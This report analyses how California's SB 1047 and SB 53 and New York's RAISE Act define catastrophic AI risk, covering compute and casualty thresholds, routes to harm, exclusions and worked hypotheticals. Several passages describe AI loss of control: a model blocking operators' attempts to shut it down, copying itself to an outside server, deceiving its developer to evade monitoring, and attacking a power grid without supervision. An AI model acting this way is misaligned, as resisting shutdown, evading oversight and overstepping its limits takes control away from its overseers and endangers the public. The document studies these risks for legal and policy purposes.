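# Deaths and Dollars Instead of Extinction: How US State AI Bills Define Catastrophic Risk

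## The three bills and the words for large-scale AI risk

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Each bill puts duties on companies that train very large AI models and describes the disasters they must guard against in terms of casualties and dollars of damage. None makes human extinction the legal test, although several of the best-known people in the field had signed a public warning about extinction in 2023.

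### Existential risk and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The standard AI example is a system much more capable than humans that permanently escapes human control and leaves people either dead or with no further say in what happens to them.

In general use, catastrophic risk means a risk of very large harm that need not end humanity. For example, if an AI model guided a small group through making a pathogen and the outbreak killed ten thousand people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive and could recover.

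SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act also use "catastrophic risk" as a defined legal term, with a much lower threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis of SB 53, gives the threshold as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Human extinction would also meet the threshold, so the legal term can cover it but doesn't distinguish it from a disaster in one city. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" instead.

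### Frontier models and the two thresholds

The bills apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. SB 1047 called them "covered models". Developers train a model by running an enormous number of small arithmetic operations that adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The number of operations is the usual measure of training compute, and the bills set the compute threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

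The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, includes the SB 1047 author's explanation for the threshold of 10^26 operations. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. He estimated that the largest models of the day had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Safety tests on those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to start testing for such capabilities in anything larger. President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the same threshold for its reporting rules. The committee named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, but by the author's estimate even they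 fell below the threshold, which he had set for the next generation of models.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that a small, badly made model can be more dangerous than a large, careful one. The point about size is fair, since compute is a stand-in for danger. It is a practical one because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet tell what the model will be able to do. Drafters later added tests based on money. The final SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no cost test, but they reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

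The harm threshold, which is separate from the compute threshold, is the number of casualties or dollars of damage that a harm must reach to fall under a bill's definition. It is mass casualties or $500 million in most of SB 1047's categories, and 50 people or $1 billion in the two laws that followed. A company takes on duties when it crosses the compute threshold, whether or not its model ever hurts anyone, and the harm threshold determines how large a disaster those duties concern. If a model trained with a hundredth of the required compute helped someone kill 200 people, the deaths would be well above SB 53's harm threshold, but the developer would have had no duties under the law unless it also had a model above the compute threshold.

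Each definition also counts casualties and dollar losses only if a model was involved in one of the ways it lists. One is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Another, in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user.

### What each bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which passed both chambers before Newsom vetoed it. The passed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a full shutdown before it began training a covered model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it would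 have been barred from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill also provided for yearly outside audits from 2026 and for lawsuits by the state attorney general.

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not ban the release of risky models. Large developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a theft of model weights or a loss of control that results in death or injury. Committee staff described the approach as "very light-touch", and the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025)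 likewise describes SB 1047 as stricter. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on terms she had negotiated with the legislature. New York puts such terms into a chapter amendment, a law that changes the act after it is signed. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, show that the amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and borrows its language on frameworks and transparency reports. The two laws differ mostly in supervision. In New York, a developer has 72 hours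 to report a critical safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write rules. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fees on the developers will pay for the office, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025).

### From the 2023 outline to January 1, 2027

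Wiener released an outline of his idea in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. Most of the California dates below come from two pages on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*. The final vote on SB 53 comes from LegiScan's *CA SB53*. For New York, the date of introduction comes from the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the later steps come from Pozza and colleagues.

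| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes his outline |
| February 7, 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 21, 2024 | The California Senate passes SB 1047 |
| August 28–29, 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, and the Senate approves the final text a day later |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March 5, 2025 | The RAISE Act enters the New York legislature |
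| May 28, 2025 | The California Senate passes SB 53 |
| June 2025 | The New York legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| September 12–13, 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, and the Senate approves the final text by 29 votes to 8 |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment to the RAISE Act |
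| January 1, 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

That last date had not changed as of early December 2026. Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) that New York opened an online portal on November 10 and told large developers to register there by January 1. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from later in November, gives the same effective date and notes that the state attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

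The date faces a limited threat from Washington. Hochul signed the act about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, as Axios noted in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order is not a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) found at the end of November that Congress had still passed nothing to override the states. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, two of which make up the substance of the RAISE Act. In November, however, Trahan proposed a version that would preserve state laws more protective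 than the federal one. The bill was still pending at the start of December, when Keith (2026) covered a debate on it in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### The extinction statement and the sponsors of SB 1047

Two public letters in the first half of 2023 had brought a much larger fear to legislators' attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, then published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no proposal for a law or an agency,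 which made it easy for people with different politics to sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head companies that a frontier AI law would regulate.

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that backs it. In New York, the sponsors are legislators. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of the group that had published the extinction statement. The others were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that works on AI policy. These two groups later sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, but the Action Fund did not sponsor that bill.

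The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the statement in full in their analysis of SB 1047 and wrote of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". The legislature had already encountered this vocabulary in the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines from a conference of AI researchers and scholars, which it endorsed in 2018. According to the committee's summary, the principles include a recognition that the risks of AI "are potentially catastrophic or existential".

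The Center for AI Safety had named extinction in a single sentence, but neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the roughly 25 pages of SB 1047, the bill its sister organisation sponsored. The bill comes closest in its opening findings, in a passage about AI that is not "properly subject to human controls" and could help to create and spread weapons of mass destruction. The campaign's public explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, referred only to "extreme risks" and "societal-scale catastrophes".

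## What counts as catastrophic in each bill

The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations from the first bill to the last, but legislators rewrote the definition of a catastrophe several times. The table below compares an early and a late version for each bill.

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 comes from a staff analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), and the later version comes from the enrolled text, the final wording the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also comes from a staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and the final version comes from the act itself, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The RAISE Act's definition as of June 2025 comes from a law firm's summary, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI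 Safety and Education Act* (2025), and the amended definition comes from the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Version | Casualties | Dollars | Routes to harm | Exclusions | Inflation adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number, for CBRN weapons only | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; autonomous conduct that would be a crime; comparably severe threats | No list, but the harm must be significantly harder to cause without the model | None in the staff analysis |
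| SB 1047, enrolled text, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number, for all three named routes | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | The same three named routes; other grave harms of comparable severity | Public information; other software; harms that the developer's activities did not cause or enable | Yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapon; cyberattack; serious crime with limited human intervention; evading control | None in the staff analysis | None in the staff analysis |
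| SB 53, final act, September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapon; cyberattack or listed crime with no meaningful human oversight; evading control | Public information; other software; lawful federal activity; lost equity value | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapon; autonomous conduct that would be a crime | Some harms inflicted by another person | None in the definition |
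| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Same as the final SB 53 | Same as the final SB 53 | None |

### SB 1047 and the undefined "mass casualties"

SB 1047 defined catastrophic harm using two measures, $500 million of damage and "mass casualties," but did not specify how many casualties that meant or whether injured people counted along with the dead. In ordinary use, "casualty" can mean either. Emergency planners call an event a mass casualty incident when there are more patients than local resources can treat, which in a rural county might mean a dozen people. A court could have adopted that meaning or required hundreds of deaths.

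The March 2024 version also counted casualties only when a CBRN weapon caused them. For cyberattacks and autonomous crime, it counted only monetary damage, so a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, killed 300 patients and caused $50 million in damage would have met neither named measure. The enrolled text fixed this by counting mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crime too.

Both versions had a catch-all, which in the enrolled text covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the named ones. Under the March version, a lawyer in the hospital example would have relied on the catch-all. It was the only open-ended category in any of the six versions, and it could cover a disaster nobody had thought to list. But developers had to assess a model for critical harms before release, and the catch-all gave them little idea of what to test for. Comparing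 a harm's severity with that of the named harms didn't help much either, because one of the two benchmarks was undefined.

Between March and August, the drafters also shifted the definition from the model's abilities to the harm itself. The March version defined a "hazardous capability" as an ability of the model that someone could use to cause one of the harms, where the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. This included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. The enrolled text defined the harm and placed the ban on risky releases in a separate provision.

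### The five conditions in SB 53

Suppose a developer finds in pre-release testing that its new model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. This is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if five conditions are all met.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the act defines neither word. The test result has plainly made this risk foreseeable, and "material" presumably rules out remote or trivial possibilities. Because the definition concerns a risk, the developer has to address the problem before anyone is hurt.

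The developer must also have contributed materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. "Storage" covers theft of the weights from a badly guarded server, and "use" covers the company's own work with an unreleased model. The model need not be the main cause of the harm, but its contribution would hardly be material if the student could have made the nerve agent just as easily without it.

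Under the final act, the harm must arise from a single incident. The July 2025 version covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model that nobody is supervising steals $2,000 from each of a million people over six months. The $2 billion loss would count under the July wording, because the thefts form one scheme. Under the final act, a developer could argue that the thefts were a million small incidents, and the act doesn't define "incident".

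The harm must also include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deaths and injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Summaries often leave out the injuries. Even the synopsis in the September 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths". The victims can be anywhere, since the definition has no geographical limit.

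Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things. It can provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, as in the nerve agent case. It can act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or engage in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

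The drafters narrowed the cyberattack route between July and September. In July, a model only had to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final act covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the attack therefore falls outside this route, however large the damage. SB 1047's enrolled text would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack, if the target was critical infrastructure.

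Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 brought smaller disasters under the definition, even as the drafters narrowed most of the rest of it during the same months. As a result, the final act covers weapons incidents with fewer casualties than the July version did, but it covers fewer of the cyberattacks in which people take part.

### Loss of control in the text

SB 1047 never listed loss of control as a separate route. Its closest provision covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. By July 2025, SB 53 had a separate route for a model that evades control, and the final act kept it. This route requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If a model managing a chemical plant blocked its operators' attempts to switch it off, and the resulting leak seriously injured 60 people, the incident could qualify even if a human who did the same thing would not have committed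 a crime.

The act's legislative findings also list loss of control, alongside hacking and biological attacks, as a source of catastrophic risk. A large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company is using it internally. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident concern control. One is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

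Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk under the act only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage are at stake. The act doesn't define evasion. A model that copies itself to an outside server has clearly evaded control, but it is less clear whether the term covers an agent that misunderstands its instructions and deletes a company's files when its user could have stopped it.

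### How New York's definition changed

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, counted harm as catastrophic only if it came from a CBRN weapon or from autonomous crime by an AI model. The test for autonomous crime was harder to meet than in an earlier New York State Senate version, which covered a model acting with "limited human intervention". The passed text required "no meaningful human intervention". An AI agent whose work an employee glanced at once an hour could have qualified under the earlier wording, but under the passed text the developer could argue that the hourly check was meaningful.

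The chapter amendment of 2026 replaced this definition with California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two laws now define catastrophic risk in the same way. The amendment largely weakened developers' duties, as most reports of it have stressed, but it broadened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. It halved the number of casualties required and added loss of control as a possible cause of the harm. It also required the harm to come from a single incident and covered fewer crimes. The June version covered any offence in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would include arson. The amended act names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, along with cyberattacks.

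Neither state's final law adjusts the $1 billion threshold for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so the threshold will slowly become easier to reach. SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review and recommend updates each year to only the definitions that determine which models and developers are covered.

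### What the definitions exclude

The most important exclusion is for public information. If a model tells a poisoner something that any library book on poisons contains, the resulting deaths don't count. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a plain-language guide to the bill, describes the excluded information as "already publicly available". The legal wording is more specific, and it changed between the two California bills.

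SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't mention an ordinary person, so a procedure printed in one obscure technical journal might now count as public. But SB 53 is harder on developers in two ways. The public source must contain the information in "a substantially similar form", so a model that assembles fragments from forty papers into a working recipe has arguably produced something that isn't public, even though every fragment is. The source also can't be another foundation model, so developers can't defend themselves, as they could have under SB 1047, by pointing to a smaller chatbot below the compute threshold that gave the same answer.

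Both bills also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, as when a hacking program uses a frontier model only to translate its menus. SB 53 also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity, which would cover a lawful military strike planned with the help of a frontier model.

Lost equity value doesn't count as property damage in SB 53 or in the amended RAISE Act. If a cyberattack stole $200 million from a bank and cut its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count toward the $1 billion threshold. Without the exclusion, the attack might have passed the threshold, because both laws define property as "tangible or intangible" and a share in a company is intangible property. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the drafters added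 the equity, public-information and federal-activity exclusions after July, while narrowing SB 53 to meet its opponents' objections.

Under the passed text of New York's June 2025 version, published by the New York State Senate, harm inflicted by a person who chose to misuse a model counted against the developer only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended act has no such test, and it leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible.

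### Two common misreadings

Summaries sometimes present the routes as alternatives to the threshold. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a news report from an association of privacy professionals, describes the RAISE Act's critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in damages, then lists the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and acts without meaningful human intervention as further items. On that reading, a small theft by an AI agent acting on its own would count as critical harm.

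The passed definition covers casualties or damage that a model causes or materially enables "through either" of two routes, so it requires both a large enough harm and a listed route. SB 53 has the same structure, since the incident must involve a model "doing any of" three things. Under both definitions, either casualties or dollar damage can meet the size requirement, and any one of the listed routes is enough. If a frontier model's faulty arithmetic led engineers to build a bridge that collapsed and killed 80 people, the deaths would exceed SB 53's threshold, but the collapse would not qualify because no listed route would apply.

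A developer can be penalised even if the threshold is never crossed. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. None of these violations requires an injury. A company that knowingly claimed its model couldn't help make nerve agents, when its own tests had shown that it could, would be liable even if nobody had tried to make one. The amended RAISE Act lists the same violations.

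The duty to report incidents also begins well below the harm threshold. One bodily injury is enough if it results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. A large developer that concealed such an injury could therefore face a penalty even though the harm was one-fiftieth of what the definition of catastrophic risk requires.

SB 1047's main fines depended on harm, but it didn't have to be a critical harm. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) noted that the bill had been narrowed to allow civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat. The enforcement section confirms this for developers that breached their safety duties. They could be fined if a violation killed or injured even one person, damaged property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The fine could reach 10 percent of the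 cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. The bill covered newly trained models only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation involving such a model would have been more than $10 million.

Some of SB 1047's remedies were available before any harm occurred. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against any violation, including the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters could also have been fined up to $50,000 for a first failure to carry out required customer checks. So Morgan Lewis's summary is accurate for the largest penalties but a little too broad for the whole bill.

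### Three invented cases

Three hypothetical cases show how the versions differ. In the first, an attacker uses detailed help from a frontier model to make a toxin and releases it in a train station, seriously injuring sixty people but killing no one. In the second, a frontier model acting without supervision attacks California's power grid and causes $700 million in damage, with no casualties. In the third, a medical chatbot built on a frontier model gives bad advice that seriously harms 200 users, one at a time, over a year. In all three cases, no exclusion applies, and the toxin and grid attacks would have been much harder to carry out without the model.

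| Version | Toxin release | Grid attack | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Unclear | Yes | Unlikely |
| SB 1047, enrolled text | Unclear | Yes | Unlikely, but arguable |
| SB 53, July 2025 | No | No | No |
| SB 53, final act | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No | No | Unlikely, but arguable |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Yes | No | No |

The toxin release causes 60 serious injuries, which is above the threshold of 50 in the two final laws but below the threshold of 100 in the mid-2025 versions. Under SB 1047, whether the release qualifies depends on whether 60 injured people are "mass casualties". Under both final laws, the developer would also have to report the release as a critical safety incident.

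The result is reversed for the grid attack. Its $700 million in damage was enough under SB 1047 but falls short of the $1 billion required in every later version. SB 1047's threshold was adjusted for inflation, but it would have taken about 12 years of 3 percent inflation to rise above $700 million. The final SB 53 generally wouldn't require a report of the attack either, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version also covered loss of control that damaged property, so it would have required a report if the model had escaped control. This is a substantial gap in a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models, since a $700 million attack on the grid by an unsupervised model would be a clear warning.

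A harm below the threshold can still affect a developer's duties because SB 53 defines a risk. A model that can do $700 million of damage to a power grid can probably do more than $1 billion under worse conditions. The developer would have to address that possibility in its framework and summarise the assessment in its transparency report. The "no" in the table means only that this particular event is too small to be a catastrophe under the law.

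The medical case doesn't qualify, for a different reason. Two hundred serious injuries exceed every casualty figure in the bills, but ordinary bad advice is neither a weapon nor a cyberattack, and no one has lost control of the chatbot. The final SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require the harm to come from a single incident, and these injuries come from 200 separate conversations.

SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act left slightly more room for argument because neither had a single-incident rule. If the advice was so dangerous that a human would have committed a crime of recklessness by giving it, a lawyer could have argued that the chatbot's conduct fell under the autonomous-crime route. SB 1047's catch-all offered another possible argument, but both seem weak for ordinary mistakes. The injured users could still sue under existing law because all three bills leave other legal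 duties and remedies in place.

### The numbers beside real disasters

Two attacks that did not involve AI show how large the thresholds are. The 2001 anthrax letters, the worst biological attack in US history, killed five people and sickened 17, according to the FBI. That is less than half the casualties needed under SB 53, so a repeat of the attack with a frontier model's help would fall below the harm threshold unless it did more than $1 billion in property damage. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, also according to the FBI, which is more than any casualty figure in the table.

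The closest comparison for the dollar threshold is NotPetya, malicious software that spread through company networks worldwide in June 2017. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars. A similar attack could pass the $1 billion mark, although part of NotPetya's cost was lost business, and it is uncertain how much of that would count as property damage or loss. More importantly, people directed the attack, so the cyberattack route in the final SB 53 would not have applied even if they had used a frontier model as an assistant.

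A large bombing could meet the casualty threshold, but the deadliest biological attack in US history would not. The dollar threshold is harder to reach because few cyberattacks have done $1 billion in damage, and people rather than AI carried out those that did.

### Where extinction fits

All six definitions set a minimum for harm but no maximum, so each would cover human extinction by a route it lists. If a frontier model helped someone design a pathogen that killed everyone, the deaths would count as mass casualties under SB 1047 and would far exceed the minimum of 50 or 100 people under the other two bills.

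Extinction through loss of control also qualifies, though under different provisions. The July and final versions of SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act, cover it directly as a model evading control. Under SB 1047's enrolled text and the June version of the RAISE Act, it would count as autonomous crime, because a human who deliberately killed everyone would be guilty of murder. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 measured autonomous crime only in dollars, but the destruction would surely exceed $500 million, and the catch-all could also apply.

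Legislative staff understood that the bill's wording covered human extinction, even though the bill didn't use the word "extinction". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control that could result in human extinction.

However, the coverage leaves out some ways humanity could in principle lose its future permanently without mass deaths. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems over several decades until they could no longer take them back. If this involved no single incident, crime or property damage, it would fall outside SB 53's definition. The same problem arises for a slow extinction with many causes, none of which a court could identify as one incident.

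SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and it leaves unclear whether a small chance of an enormous harm is material. With about eight billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A developer that judges materiality by probability alone could leave that risk out of its assessment, while one that also considers the size of the harm would treat it as far more serious than a likely accident with 51 injuries. The act supports either reading, and each developer sets the thresholds in its own framework.

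## Why the drafters chose deaths and dollars

Wiener, Bores and their allies often explained why their bills covered weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI, but they said much less about why the thresholds were $500 million or 50 casualties.

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, helped shape SB 1047. In August 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that Wiener's interest grew out of conversations with people in San Francisco who were thinking about these risks. Wiener published his outline and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. The three co-sponsors supplied much of the technical substance.

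Wiener gave a similar account a year later in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025). Asked why SB 53 concentrated on deaths, cyberattacks and bioweapons, he said that startup founders and engineers had brought him the issue and that the bill "was never intended to cover the field". Other bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams. His answer explains why the definitions leave out most everyday harms from AI, but not why they measure the remaining harms in casualties and dollars.

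### Three dangers from a federal order

Calvin described SB 1047 as an attempt to "pick up where the Biden executive order left off". President Biden's order of October 2023 singled out three dangers: help with CBRN weapons, severe cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control. Wiener confirmed at an Assembly hearing in June 2024 that the bill borrowed from the order. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he complained that people had told him to look to the federal government and then criticised him for doing so.

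The drafters followed the order closely on weapons and cyberattacks, but loss of control did not become a separate route until SB 53.

The order set no casualty or dollar threshold for these dangers. It didn't need one because it described what a model might be able to do and required companies to report on their most powerful models. SB 1047 would have barred some models from release. Its drafters probably added a harm threshold because a ban needs a clearer limit than a reporting rule does, although none of them gave that explanation.

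Industry groups also noticed the difference. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) includes a letter in which a coalition of trade associations acknowledged that the bill shared some of the order's goals. But the coalition called "hazardous capability" a novel concept and wanted California to wait for federal testing standards.

President Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal precedent, on January 20, 2025, thirteen days after Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53. By that September, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, relied instead on a group of experts that Newsom had convened after his veto. In their final report, in June 2025, the experts found that there was more evidence that AI could help novices with CBRN weapons, and more evidence supporting concerns about loss of control. Wiener told Zeff that he had drawn heavily on the report in writing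 SB 53. That may be why the bill added loss of control as a separate route to catastrophe, though he didn't connect the two.

### Promises the companies had already made

The drafters also pointed out that the companies had agreed to guard against many of the same dangers. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their systems before release, partly for biological and cybersecurity risks. Companies made further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Calvin said SB 1047 would turn such promises into law.

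At the June hearing, Wiener said that even if every company meant to keep its word, nobody knew who would be running it in five years or what pressure to make a profit they would face. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, added that under voluntary commitments, careful companies fall behind their competitors.

Bores made the same argument in New York. He told IAPP that the RAISE Act held developers to "even less than what they promised". In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he compared the bill to New York's minimum standards for cybersecurity, which he credited with solving a similar problem.

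These promises are a strong answer to the complaint that safety testing is impossible, since a company that promised in Seoul to test its models can hardly tell California legislators that testing is unworkable. They are a weaker answer to objections about penalties, because a company may be willing to attempt something that it wouldn't want to defend in court. They also don't help drafters choose a threshold, since a company can commit to testing for biosecurity risks without saying whether the limit should be 50 deaths or 50,000.

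### What a laboratory can test

Wiener told the June hearing that developers would have to look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk". The harms were concrete in the sense that a developer could work out what to test for, even though they had not yet happened. The campaign's explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, acknowledged that existing models lacked the capabilities in question.

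Chris Painter, policy director of METR, testified at the same hearing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took no position on the bill. Painter estimated that, for the models of the time, a developer needed less than ten weeks to gather early evidence that a model lacked the hazardous capabilities the bill described, and that such tests cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be a few percent of the training cost.

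His estimate supports the choice of routes better than the choice of thresholds. A developer can test whether a model breaks into a copy of a power company's network, but the test can't show whether a real attack would cause $400 million of damage or $600 million. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, raised this problem in April 2024. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that $500 million was "remarkably high" and extremely hard to assess in early testing. It asked Wiener to drop the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but he kept it.

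### What a court can apply

The listed harms also resemble things that public-safety law already covers. California law makes it a crime to possess or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The June 2024 text of SB 1047, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), defined autonomous crime as conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony under the Penal Code" if a human had done it with the required state of mind. Judges already apply that code, and the wording would have spared them from deciding whether an AI model can intend anything.

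Because the harms were specific, the committee's staff could check the draft against cases. An earlier version counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Staff pointed out that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener accepted an amendment that replaced the condition with an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

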